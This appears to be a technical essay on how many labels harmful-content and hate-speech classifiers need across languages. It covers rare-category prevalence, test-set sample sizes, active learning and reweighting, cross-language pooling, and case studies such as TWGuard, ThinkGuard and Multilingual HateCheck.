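Guard models, which check the prompts and answers of AI systems, add little evidence about the shape of the learning curve. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a model for Taiwan trained on 16,267 examples. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) describes a model trained on 1,000 examples and tested in six languages, including Bengali and Hindi. It ranked second in most of them. Both papers report results for only one training size, so we can't tell whether half as many examples would have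 worked as well.

The choice of target can change how languages compare. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the models pretrained on Spanish and Hindi needed the same number of labels, 500, to reach about 95% of their 2,000-label scores. With 500 labels, the Spanish model had a macro-F1 of 0.80 and the Hindi model 0.57. If the target is instead a macro-F1 of 0.70, Spanish needs about 200 labels, while Hindi does not reach that score even with 2,000.

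As in the Yorùbá data, macro-F1 can hide a weak result on the harmful category. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a Danish dataset of about 3,300 comments, 425 of them offensive. The best system published with the dataset had a macro-F1 of 0.70, the average of its F1 scores of 0.92 on harmless comments and 0.48 on offensive ones.

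## Rare categories in training and testing

In the Danish dataset, 13% of the comments are offensive. Ordinary traffic contains far less harm. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, drew 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, all posted on one day in 2022. Native speakers judged 0.29% of them hateful, and 0.025% both hateful and violent, on average across the languages. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled prompts sent to OpenAI's models and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful threats in 0.017%.

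A classifier learns to recognize harm mostly from harmful examples. At the rates of hateful and violent content on Twitter, labeling 5,000 random tweets would yield about 15 hateful examples and perhaps one violent one.

### How many random labels it takes

To find k harmful examples at prevalence π, a team must label about k/π randomly chosen posts on average. At 1% prevalence, finding 200 harmful examples takes about 20,000 posts on average, and about 22,500 to be 95% sure. At 50 posts a day, the limit used to protect annotators of toxic memes, one person would need 400 working days to label 20,000 posts, even with a single judgement per post.

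The table extends the calculation to other prevalences and adds two columns about testing, explained below. The second and third rows from the bottom are the most relevant to a moderation team, since the average prevalence of hateful tweets is 0.29%.

| Prevalence | Random labels for 200 harmful training examples | Random labels to measure a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05 | Precision with 80% recall and 2% of harmless posts flagged |
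|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 492 | 98% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,920 | 68% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 24,600 | 29% |
| 0.29% | 69,000 | 84,800 | 10% |
| 0.025% | 800,000 | 984,000 | 1% |

The test set needs harmful examples of its own, because harmless posts provide no information about recall. Medical researchers have the same problem when they check whether a test detects a rare disease, and call recall "sensitivity". They often use Buderer's formula, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out:

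n = z²·r·(1 − r) / (L²·π)

Here r is the recall the team expects, L is the margin of error it will accept on either side, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a recall of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, the formula without π gives 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05², or 246 harmful examples. Dividing by a prevalence π of 1% gives about 24,600 random labels, more than the training set required.

The team doesn't know the recall in advance, and a recall near 0.50 requires the most examples to measure: 384 harmful examples for the same margin, or 38,400 random labels at 1% prevalence. Narrower margins require many more. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, which uses a slightly more cautious calculation, gives a total sample of 8,040 for a recall of 0.50 at 5% prevalence when the whole interval is 0.10 wide, and 31,480 when it is 0.05 wide.

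Even a perfect test result is weak evidence if the test set contains few harmful posts. A classifier that catches all 300 harmful posts in a test set could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, because a classifier with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 1% of posts are harmful, finding 300 harmful ones requires labeling about 30,000 randomly sampled posts.

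Few projects can afford test sets of this size. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) labelled 30,000 random tweets from Nigeria and found 49 hateful ones. With 49 examples, a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

A plan based on the average prevalence across categories underestimates how many labels the rare ones need. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a trial of a test for respiratory infections whose target of about 1,500 participants assumed an average prevalence of 10% across the infections. An infection with 1% prevalence would supply only about 15 positive samples, so the protocol planned to add archived and artificial samples for the rarer infections. A moderation team that has promised a certain recall on threats should base its test budget on the prevalence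 of threats, which may be a tenth of the prevalence of hate.

### Precision at low prevalence

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the prevalence, then

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π)).

Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 2%, and 1,000 of 100,000 posts are harmful. It flags 800 of the harmful posts and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 29%. On a balanced test set, the same classifier has a precision of 98%. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.8% at 1% prevalence, and to about 0.2% at 0.29% prevalence.

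Tonneau and colleagues measured this drop on real tweets in their Nigerian study. They scored each classifier by average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging. The mean across the classifiers was 74% on held-out tweets from a training collection rich in hate, 82% on a set of high-scoring tweets of which half were hateful, and 21% on the random tweets. Rarity probably explains much of the difference, though the hateful tweets in the random sample were also more varied than those in the training collection.

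A learning curve measured on an enriched test set therefore shows the wrong scores for deployment, and the target score shifts with them. A team can correct for prevalence by recording recall and the false-positive rate separately at each training size and putting both into the formula with the real prevalence. The correction works only if the harmful and harmless posts in the test set resemble those in real traffic, and posts found by keyword search usually don't.

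### Categories that disappear in the overall score

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful posts, 10 of them threats. A classifier that catches 900 of the other 990 and no threats has an overall recall of 90%. If it also caught every threat, its overall recall would rise to only 91%. Macro-F1 gives rare categories more weight, but it can still hide a complete failure on one of them. With eight categories, an F1 of 0.80 on seven and zero on the eighth gives a macro-F1 of 0.70.

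In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide one of the few scaling results for a guard model that include both kinds of score. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, on English questions and answers from BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts unsafe exchanges into several categories of harm. They trained it to give a verdict, then name the categories, then explain its decision. They also tried putting the explanation first, and training on the labels without explanations.

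| Training | Examples | Overall F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then explanation (ThinkGuard) | 9,000 | 69.9 | 62.6 |
| Verdict, then explanation (ThinkGuard) | 15,000 | 82.3 | 76.4 |
| Explanation, then verdict | 9,000 | 71.0 | 60.9 |
| Explanation, then verdict | 15,000 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| Labels only | 15,000 | 83.7 | 75.4 |

ThinkGuard's overall F1 rose by about 12 points and its macro-F1 by 14 with the last 6,000 examples, so neither score had leveled off. Wen and colleagues describe the gains at 3,000 and 6,000 examples as modest. A forecast made from those early results would probably have been too pessimistic, as with other curves that improve suddenly.

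The two scores can also rank models differently. With 15,000 examples, putting the explanation first lowered overall F1 by less than one point but macro-F1 by seven, so the model must have become much worse on some of the less common categories. The labels-only model had the best overall F1 but a lower macro-F1 than ThinkGuard. A team that cares most about one category needs a separate curve for it, plotted against the number of examples in that category.

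### Why a rare category stops improving

A flat curve for a rare category can have at least four causes, and buying more labels for randomly sampled examples makes sense for only one of them.

A learning curve may be flat because the labels include too few positives, the examples that belong to the category. The quickest way to check is to replot the curve against the number of positives instead of all labels. In the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, XLM-T's Hindi score stayed flat over 300 labels, but those labels contained only about 36 hateful tweets. A Spanish team would have had that many after 86 labels. The flat French curve from Ghorbanpour and colleagues ended at about 19 hateful posts, so the useful part of the curve may not have begun.

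Replotting can also rule out scarcity. With 2,000 labels, the Hindi classifier was trained on about 240 hateful tweets and had an F1 of 0.56, while the Spanish one reached 0.70 with about 84. Some of the gap comes from the test sets, because F1 is lower when harm is rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate are the same. If the Hindi recall is also much lower, the team should look for another cause.

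A hundred posts built around the same slur may teach a classifier little more than ten would. Repetitive examples can also teach it to treat a harmless phrase as hateful. OpenAI's training data had 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants." Of these, 17 were hateful, and Markov and colleagues found that their model could flag the phrase even when it appeared alone.

To check for repetition, a team can divide the harmful test posts into those that contain its search terms and those that don't, and compare recall on the two groups. If recall is high only on posts with the search terms, more labels from the same search will not help. In the Nigerian study, Tonneau and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training classifiers on two samples of the same size with the same share of hateful tweets. They collected one sample by keyword and used a classifier to choose the other, which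 was more varied. Every model they compared did better on random tweets when trained on the more varied sample.

**Annotator disagreement.** When annotators contradict each other, the test score levels off no matter how many labels the team buys. In the eight-language study, agreement on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The percentage of matching labels can hide this problem when a category is rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators labeling scams gave the same answer more than 97% of the time, but their agreement averaged only 0.25 on the chance-corrected scale.

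Even a small rate of mistakes on harmless posts can swamp a rare category. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through the arithmetic for Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. If s is the share of harmful posts that a labeller recognizes and e the share of harmless posts that the labeller wrongly marks as harmful, the measured prevalence is

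s·π + e·(1 − π).

Of the 20,000 random posts in the earlier example, 200 are harmful. An annotator who labels all 200 correctly but also marks 1% of the 19,800 harmless posts as harmful will produce 398 "harmful" examples, about half of which are wrong.

Most mistakes of this kind are among the posts marked harmful, so a team should concentrate its checks there. For each category, Markov and colleagues had an auditor review 10 posts that annotators had marked as harmful and 10 that the model had scored as probably harmful. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged examples where the model's prediction differed from the label and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled every flagged example.

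Keeping the labels fixed and changing the pretrained model can show whether the problem is a model that lacks the language. Tonneau and colleagues did this with Nigerian tweets, mostly in English, with some in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa and Yorùbá. XLM-T had an average precision of 22.5% on the random sample. A model with the same design and the same 4,012 training labels reached 33.1% when its extra pretraining used the same number of tweets, all of them Nigerian. Pretraining on African languages didn't help by itself, since AfriBERTa, a model built for them, scored 12.5%. Its pretraining text may have been too unlike tweets.

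Reading the missed posts can show what kind of language the model has not learned. Llama Guard 3, the model that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned, missed 58 of 133 unsafe prompts in a test from Taiwan. About 69% of the missed prompts used a style of mock question common on Taiwanese forums. Of two other examples in the test, one depended on a local Hokkien word and the other on an implied wish for gay people to die out.

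### TWGuard as a worked case

The test from Taiwan comes from *TWGuard* (April 2026), which describes how a telecom company's laboratory adapted Llama Guard 3 to the Chinese used there. The developers collected prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot, and post titles from the Gossiping board of PTT, a large forum. They scored everything with Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, then sent only a selection to annotators, with at least two people labelling each item.

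| | Chatbot prompts | Forum post titles |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 21,012 | about 76,000 |
| Labelled by people | 930 | 2,009 |
| Unsafe | 48 | 621 |
| Safe | 882 | 968 |
| Excluded as unclear or outside the criteria | 0 | 420 |

More than 97,000 items yielded 669 unsafe examples, and only 48 of those came from the kind of text that a guard model has to classify. The developers also dropped about a fifth of the labelled forum titles, including those that annotators were unsure about, so the remaining task is probably easier than the real one.

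To get more unsafe prompts, the developers gave the 882 safe ones to a language model without safety training and asked it to make each one unsafe. It wrote three versions of each, or about 2,650 in total. Annotators judged 633 of them unsafe, and the developers added those to the dataset. This nearly doubled the number of unsafe examples, but annotators had to read about four prompts for each one kept.

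The final collection holds 1,302 unsafe and 16,832 safe examples, so 7.18% is unsafe. The developers set this share by choosing how many safe examples to include. They call it a natural distribution because real conversations in ToxicChat, the dataset of chatbot prompts, have a similar unsafe share. In their own chatbot data, however, the screening found 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012, or 0.23%. It will have missed some, but the true share would have to be about 30 times higher to reach 7.18%.

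The label count is also misleading. The training set has 16,267 examples, but annotators had found only 1,850 safe ones in the two sources. Most of the rest must be items that the screening tools scored as low-risk and that people apparently never labelled. If the tools missed unsafe slang, posts containing it entered the training data as safe examples.

The developers then trained two balanced versions, one with the generated examples and one without, and tested all versions on 133 unsafe and 532 safe examples. The table adds the number of unsafe training examples and the number of mistakes, both calculated from the published rates.

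| Training set | Total | Unsafe | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsafe missed | Safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama Guard 3) | – | – | 0.843 | 0.564 | 0.676 | 58 | 14 |
| "Natural" share, 7.18% unsafe | 16,267 | 1,168 | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 8 | 1 |
| Balanced, with generated examples | 2,336 | 1,168 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced, without generated examples | 1,078 | 535 | 0.935 | 0.977 | 0.956 | 3 | 9 |

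The two larger training sets, with 2,336 and 16,267 labels, contain the same number of unsafe examples. The larger one has about 14,000 more safe examples, but its F1 is only 0.003 higher. A learning curve plotted against all labels would therefore be almost flat between the two sizes, while plotting against unsafe examples would put both results at the same position on the horizontal axis. Even the smallest set, with 535 unsafe examples, delivered nearly all of the improvement over the original model.

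The extra safe examples mainly made the model flag fewer examples. It wrongly flagged one safe example instead of five, but missed eight unsafe ones instead of five. Raising the balanced model's threshold might have had much the same effect, although average precision was slightly better with the larger set (0.970 against 0.950).

These differences rest on a handful of examples, but they would matter a great deal at a realistic prevalence. If 0.23% of prompts are unsafe, the published error rates imply a precision of about 53% for the "natural" version, 19% for the balanced version with generated examples and 12% for the balanced version without them. The 53% is very uncertain because it is based on one false flag among 532 safe examples, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1%. That rate would reduce precision to 18%. The safe test examples came from the same low-scoring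 pool as the safe training examples, so the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts could well be higher than in the test.

### Finding harmful examples cheaply

Labeling random samples costs too much for most rare categories, so teams search for harmful posts instead. The usual search methods all require fewer labels, but they also change what the learning curve and the test set measure.

**Active learning** uses the current classifier to choose what people label next. In an experiment at OpenAI, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 pieces of real traffic and chose about 2,000 to label. Some were random, some had high scores for a harmful category, and some had scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. For comparison, they repeated the process with random choices alone. The table converts the shares they found into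 the number of examples in each batch of 2,000 labels.

| Category | Expected in 2,000 random labels | Expected in 2,000 labels chosen by active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 10 | 198 |
| Hate | 3 | 62 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | fewer than 1 | 13 |

Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many examples, depending on the category, and after three rounds the classifier trained on them was better in every category. But finding 200 examples of hateful threats would still take about 30,000 labels. If 0.03% of posts contain hateful threats, as in the random batches, the method would also need a pool of at least 670,000 unlabelled posts to find 200, which a team working in a small language may not have.

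In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) measured how many labels active learning saves when abuse is rare. They made pools of 20,000 already labeled English Wikipedia comments or tweets, of which 5%, 10% or 50% were abusive. Starting with 20 examples found by keyword, they repeatedly revealed the labels of the 50 examples a small pretrained language model was least certain about. The model needed 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the macro-F1 it got from all 20,000. On Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, it needed 220 labels, 100 fewer than with random selection. Its macro-F1 on those comments eventually reached 0.855, compared with 0.807 from the full pool.

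Those numbers, though they look encouraging for a team with a small budget, leave out the test set, which had 5,000 labels, 250 of them abusive. Kirk and colleagues caution that their datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, which is easier to learn, and that the examples a model classifies with low confidence may take people longer to judge or be more distressing to read.

Active learning also moved the training set towards an even balance of abusive and harmless comments, whereas 220 random labels at 5% prevalence would include about 11 abusive ones. It must find new abuse at a lower rate as the pool runs out, so a team that fits a curve during this process is forecasting from the batches with the most abusive comments.

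**Keyword search** is simpler and needs no classifier. For the Nigerian tweets, Tonneau and colleagues listed 134 terms for hate and for groups that are often its targets, and about a third of the tweets collected with them were hateful. But 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of those terms, so a test set built from the keywords would have measured recall on only about 6% of hateful tweets. Their active learning started from the keyword sample, but 72% of the hateful tweets it found contained none of the terms.

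**Pre-screening** with an existing classifier, as in TWGuard, works well if the classifier tends to score harmful posts above harmless ones, even if its yes-or-no decisions are poor. In the eight-language study, no classifier combined high precision with high recall, but the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of all the hateful ones. Labelling only those tweets would raise the hateful share of the labelled data from 0.29% to about 4.5%, so finding 200 hateful tweets would take about 4,400 labels instead of 69,000.

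Annotators would never see the other half of the hateful tweets, and looking a little further down the list wouldn't easily find them. With the best classifier for Nigerian tweets, the top 1% contained 60% of the hateful tweets, but the top 10% contained only 76%. That classifier was trained on thousands of local labels. Perspective API, which a team might use before it has any local labels, had an average precision of only 4.3% on the same random tweets.

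### Reweighting, and where it fails

If a team knows the probability with which it selected each post for a screened test set, it can remove much of the bias by weighting each post by one divided by that probability. The estimated recall is then the total weight of the harmful posts that the classifier flagged, divided by the total weight of all harmful posts.

In this invented example, a screening tool gives high scores to 4,000 of 100,000 posts, and the team labels 2,000 posts from each group.

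| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the traffic | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| Posts labelled | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each labelled post | 2 | 48 |
| Harmful posts found | 200 | 10 |
| Harmful posts flagged by the new classifier | 180 | 2 |

Without weights, the classifier appears to catch 182 of 210 harmful posts, a recall of 87%. With weights, the 200 high-scoring posts represent 400 harmful posts in the traffic, and the 10 low-scoring ones represent 480. The estimated recall is then (360 + 96) ÷ 880, or 52%. Recall falls because more than half of the estimated harmful posts were ones the tool scored low, and the new classifier missed most of those.

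The 52% is a fairer estimate than the 87%, but it depends heavily on ten posts. If the classifier had flagged three of them instead of two, the estimate would be 57%. A tool that is weak in the target language leaves more of the harmful posts in the low-scoring group, where the team finds few examples and each has a large weight in the estimate.

Pinterest uses a version of this method every day to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its views and risk score, with a small constant added so that even the lowest-scoring items can enter the sample. Across three policy areas, using risk scores increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

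Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens when the scores get worse. With 10,000 labels and a prevalence of 0.5%, the estimated prevalence stayed correct on average, but the interval around it became up to 63% wider as the sample included fewer violating items. Relying too heavily on the scores widened the interval more. When they raised the scores to the fourth power, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was almost three times as wide as with the plain scores because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

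Even the worst scores in that simulation partly separated violating items from the rest. Scores from a tool that can't process the target language may not, in which case random sampling would be safer. Reweighting also can't correct a keyword sample, because posts without the keywords had no chance of being selected.

For this reason, the random share that Markov and colleagues kept in every batch is worth copying, though a small one can't rule out many missed harmful posts. Suppose the team in the invented example had found no harmful posts among its 2,000 low-scoring ones. By the same reasoning as for zero misses in 300, up to 0.15% of the low-scoring group could still be harmful. That would be 144 posts, compared with 400 in the high-scoring group, so the tool could be missing about a quarter of all harmful posts. Lowering that upper limit from a quarter to 7% would take about 10,000 low-scoring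 labels, with no harmful posts among them.

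## When added data makes the classifier worse

A team that cannot find enough harmful posts in the target language may add labelled posts from other languages, which researchers call pooling. The extra data can lower the classifier's score in the target language, an effect known as negative transfer. Training on a small or narrow dataset in the target language can also weaken what a classifier has already learned about hate from English posts, even while its score on similar local posts goes up.

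### Pooling at different budgets

In Vangala and colleagues' experiments, pooling helped less as the number of target-language labels grew. For news topics, the average gain in macro-F1 shrank from 0.20 with 25 labels to 0.09 with 100, 0.03 with 400 and almost nothing with 800. With the full target-language training set, pooling lowered the score in 9 of 16 languages, by up to 0.05. For sentiment, the average gain fell from 0.08 with 25 labels to nothing with 800, and pooling lowered the score in 8 of 12 languages with the full training set.

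These averages hide large differences between languages. The table shows how much pooling changed macro-F1.

| Language and task | 100 labels | 400 labels | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya, news | +0.150 | +0.078 | +0.045 |
| isiXhosa, news | +0.118 | +0.002 | −0.049 |
| Hausa, news | −0.040 | −0.035 | −0.031 |
| Algerian Arabic, sentiment | +0.168 | +0.093 | +0.045 |
| Igbo, sentiment | −0.070 | −0.089 | −0.037 |

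Pooling still helped with the full training set in Tigrinya and Algerian Arabic, but it already hurt with 100 labels in Hausa and Igbo. Vangala and colleagues advise dropping the pooled data after a few hundred labels, but a team can do better by training the classifier with and without the pooled data at every training set size, which needs no extra labels.

Pooled labels from other languages helped a lot when there were very few target-language labels. In 12 of the 16 news languages, a classifier trained on 25 target-language labels plus the pooled data matched one trained on 100 to 400 target-language labels alone. For Nigerian Pidgin, a classifier trained on pooled data with no Pidgin labels matched one trained on all 1,060 Pidgin articles, because the pool included English.

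### Why borrowed labels help and then hurt

The classifier gives a text x a score for each category k:

s_k(x) = b_k + Σ_j w_kj·x_j

Here x_j is how prominent the character string j is in the text, w_kj is how strongly that string counts towards category k, and b_k is a constant that tends to be higher for common categories. The pooled classifier uses the same weights for every language.

With 25 labels, a classifier trained on one language has no weights for most strings in a new article, because they never appeared in training. Data from other languages can supply some of the missing weights, such as those for loanwords and politicians' names. Once there are enough labels for the classifier to learn weights from the target language alone, the shared weights become a compromise between languages. For example, "gift" should probably count as positive in English, but it means "poison" in German,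 so a single weight cannot suit both.

The large number of labels borrowed from other languages may add to the problem. With 400 Igbo tweets and about 53,500 in other languages, less than 1% of the training data was Igbo, and pooling lowered the score by 0.089. With all 10,192 Igbo tweets, their share was 16%, and pooling lowered the score by 0.037.

The largest loss, 0.10 for Amharic sentiment, may be due to the language's script. According to the paper's description, the pooled classifier took its list of strings from the other languages' data. No other language in the sentiment benchmark uses the Ge'ez script, so the list would have matched little in an Amharic tweet beyond emoji, numbers and punctuation. The classifier's score fell from 0.345 with no Amharic labels to 0.296 with all of them. It may mainly have learned from the labels that Amharic tweets are usually neutral, which is true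 of the training set but not of the test set.

All these results come from news and sentiment, and from a classifier with no pretraining. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) trained XLM-T, the multilingual model from the hate-speech curves, to detect hate speech using thousands of tweets each in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The classifier trained on all three languages generally beat those trained on only one. Pooling may still have helped at that size because the languages are closely related and the model had seen all of them in pretraining. Pretraining does not remove the risk, though. *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training one model on several languages can hurt the low-resource ones.

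### Transfer without target-language labels

Vangala and colleagues also tested zero-shot transfer, in which a classifier trained on one language labels texts in another without any further training. They tried every ordered pair of languages and measured the share of the possible improvement that each classifier achieved:

(transferred score − majority score) / (own-language score − majority score)

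The majority score comes from always guessing the most common category. The median result was 13% for news and 4% for sentiment, and only about one pair in nine exceeded 40%.

Most of the successful pairs had an obvious similarity, such as shared vocabulary or a shared script. A classifier trained on English news closed 92% of the gap in Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English. One trained on Tigrinya closed 68% of the gap in Amharic, which uses the same Ge'ez script, and one trained on Moroccan Arabic closed 72% in Algerian Arabic. Belonging to the same language family was not enough by itself, since training on Hausa did not help with Somali or Oromo, its distant relatives.

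Some of the apparent successes came from predicting the most common label, not from any relationship between the languages. On Amharic sentiment, the classifier trained on Moroccan Arabic closed 73% of the gap and the one trained on Nigerian Pidgin closed 65%, although neither language shares a script with Amharic. Like the Xitsonga classifier described earlier, both labelled most Amharic tweets negative, and most tweets in that test set were negative.

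This explanation depends on how the majority baseline was computed. If the baseline always guessed the test set's most common category, a classifier that always answered "negative" would close none of the gap. The baseline may instead have guessed "neutral", the most common category in the training set, or the classifiers may have picked up a real signal, such as emoji. Either way, a moderation team should check recall and the false-positive rate in the target language before trusting a transferred classifier, because one that flags nearly everything could score well on a test set that contains a lot of hate speech.

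### Better on local tweets, worse on HateCheck

The Hindi and Arabic classifiers got worse on Multilingual HateCheck, a suite of 36,582 short test statements in ten languages, about 70% of them hateful. Native speakers wrote the statements, and about 89% come from templates that repeat a statement with different groups filled in. Some harmless statements resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

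Röttger and colleagues used it to test the classifiers from their learning-curve experiment. The table shows macro-F1 for XLM-T after training first on 20,000 posts from DYN21, the English dataset that annotators wrote to be difficult, and then on tweets in the target language.

| Language | Hateful share of local dataset | Local tweets, 20 labels | Local tweets, 2,000 labels | HateCheck, 20 labels | HateCheck, 200 labels | HateCheck, 2,000 labels |
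|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 42% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 32% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Italian | 42% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 23% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Hindi | 12% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

In Arabic, going from 20 to 2,000 labels raised the score on local tweets from 0.52 to 0.70 and cut the HateCheck score from 0.60 to 0.31. In Hindi, the local score rose from 0.52 to 0.60 while the HateCheck score fell from 0.57 to 0.33. With 10 labels, the HateCheck scores were higher still, at 0.67 in Arabic and 0.62 in Hindi.

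A classifier that flags nothing scores about 0.23 on HateCheck, and one that flags everything scores about 0.41. The Arabic classifier with 2,000 labels scored 0.31, which is worse than flagging everything. If it flagged no harmless cases, it caught only about 8% of the hateful ones.

The HateCheck scores also fell in both languages when the researchers started from either of their other two English datasets. The Hindi and Arabic classifiers without any English training could hardly get worse, because their scores stayed between 0.23 and 0.25 from 20 labels onwards.

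The published scores start at 10 labels, but the pooled classifier from Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues gives an idea of what is possible with none. Trained only on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, it scored 0.59 on the Arabic cases and 0.58 on the Hindi ones, far above the classifiers with 2,000 local labels.

### How the Hindi and Arabic tweets were chosen

Röttger and colleagues blame the narrow way other researchers had collected the two datasets. Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021*, describe collecting the Hindi data during India's second wave of Covid. They searched for trending hashtags about vaccine shortages, the prime minister, China and violence after an election in West Bengal. They then used a weak classifier to pick out tweets likely to be offensive, and added some it had not picked and others containing profanity.

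Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019) collected the Arabic tweets for *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* by first searching for slurs and demeaning phrases, then adding controversial topics that had attracted insults, such as Iran. Röttger and colleagues describe the search terms as related to hatred between Islamic sects, but the dataset looks broader. Only 145 of its 3,353 tweets target religion, while 877 target people's origin and 548 target gender.

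The dataset has no tweets labelled for sexual orientation and only one labelled for disability, whereas HateCheck has as many template cases about gay people as about women. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that annotators confused the labels for gender and sexual orientation, so a few tweets about sexual orientation may be labelled as gender.

A narrow choice of topics cannot fully explain the pattern. The Italian dataset defines hate speech only in terms of immigrants, Muslims and Roma, and its tweets also came from keyword searches, yet the Italian HateCheck score fell by only 0.04. Noisy labels do not explain the pattern either. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was about as low for the Portuguese tweets (0.17) as for the Arabic ones (0.20, averaged over several labelling tasks), but the Portuguese HateCheck score did not fall.

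### Other explanations for the fall

**Class shares** fit the pattern better. The two languages with large falls also had the smallest shares of hateful tweets, and Röttger and colleagues found that their classifiers moved towards labelling everything harmless. A classifier trained on data that is 12% hateful learns to predict hate rarely, but 70% of the test cases in HateCheck are hateful.

If that mismatch is the only problem, the team can correct it by changing the threshold for flagging. Let π be the hateful share in training and q the hateful share in the test. A well-calibrated classifier should then flag a case when its estimated probability of hate exceeds

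1 / (1 + [q/(1 − q)] / [π/(1 − π)]).

This gives a threshold of about 0.06 for the Hindi data, 0.11 for Arabic and 0.24 for Spanish, instead of the usual 0.5. ROC-AUC, the ranking score described earlier, would show whether the Hindi classifier still ranked hateful cases above harmless ones, which macro-F1 at a single threshold cannot show.

Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) saw an extreme version of this drift with German posts. They trained three classifiers on English data and then on machine-labelled German data with 43 harmless posts for each hateful one. One classifier then labelled every test post harmless, although the other two improved slightly.

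**Definitions of hate** may matter as much. The Hindi dataset labels hateful, offensive and profane tweets separately, and only the hateful ones make up the 12%. The 867 offensive or profane tweets therefore counted as harmless, while 566 tweets counted as hateful. In the Arabic data, 755 tweets were labelled "hateful" and at least 1,400 had a label other than "hateful" or "normal", such as "offensive" or "abusive". Adding more local labels could have taught the classifiers that insulting language is usually acceptable.

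Similar statements are labelled differently in different datasets. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that "We don't want any Russians here!" was not labelled as hate in a German dataset, while a similar remark about Mexicans was in an English one. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments in which performance dropped by more than 30% when the training and test data came from different datasets. Some drop in the HateCheck score is therefore unsurprising. But a different definition of hate would not by itself explain why the score keeps falling as labels are added, unless the classifier had started with a definition closer to HateCheck's.

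**Forgetting** would mean that the local training overwrote what the classifier had learned from English. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on large datasets were the most vulnerable. This is consistent with a drop in performance that grows as labels are added, though the evidence comes from translation. However, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that after models were adapted to Greek, almost nothing they seemed to have forgotten was really lost. Testing the Arabic and Hindi classifiers on English posts would help distinguish forgetting from a shift in the threshold.

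The test suite is also artificial. Its cases average 8.5 words, while the Hindi training tweets average 26, according to *Hate and Offensive Speech Detection in Hindi and Marathi* (Velankar, Patil and colleagues, 2021). The Hindi cases are in Latin letters, but the tweets were probably in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. The Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic, while the tweets mix several dialects with standard Arabic.

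Because HateCheck contains so much hate, classifiers that flag too much also score well on it. The pooled classifier that scored 0.59 on the Arabic cases flagged more than half of the positive statements about protected groups, and about 90% of the replies that condemned hate without quoting it. On real traffic, it would flag too many harmless posts. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues recommend using HateCheck to supplement tests on real posts. Still, a classifier that misses more than 90% of short, explicit statements of hate has a serious problem, even if the statements are artificial.

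Most of these explanations make different predictions, so a team could test them:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing topics | Recall falls mostly for groups that are absent from the local data |
| Class shares | ROC-AUC holds up, and a lower threshold restores recall |
| Different definition | Recall falls most on cases with insults or profanity |
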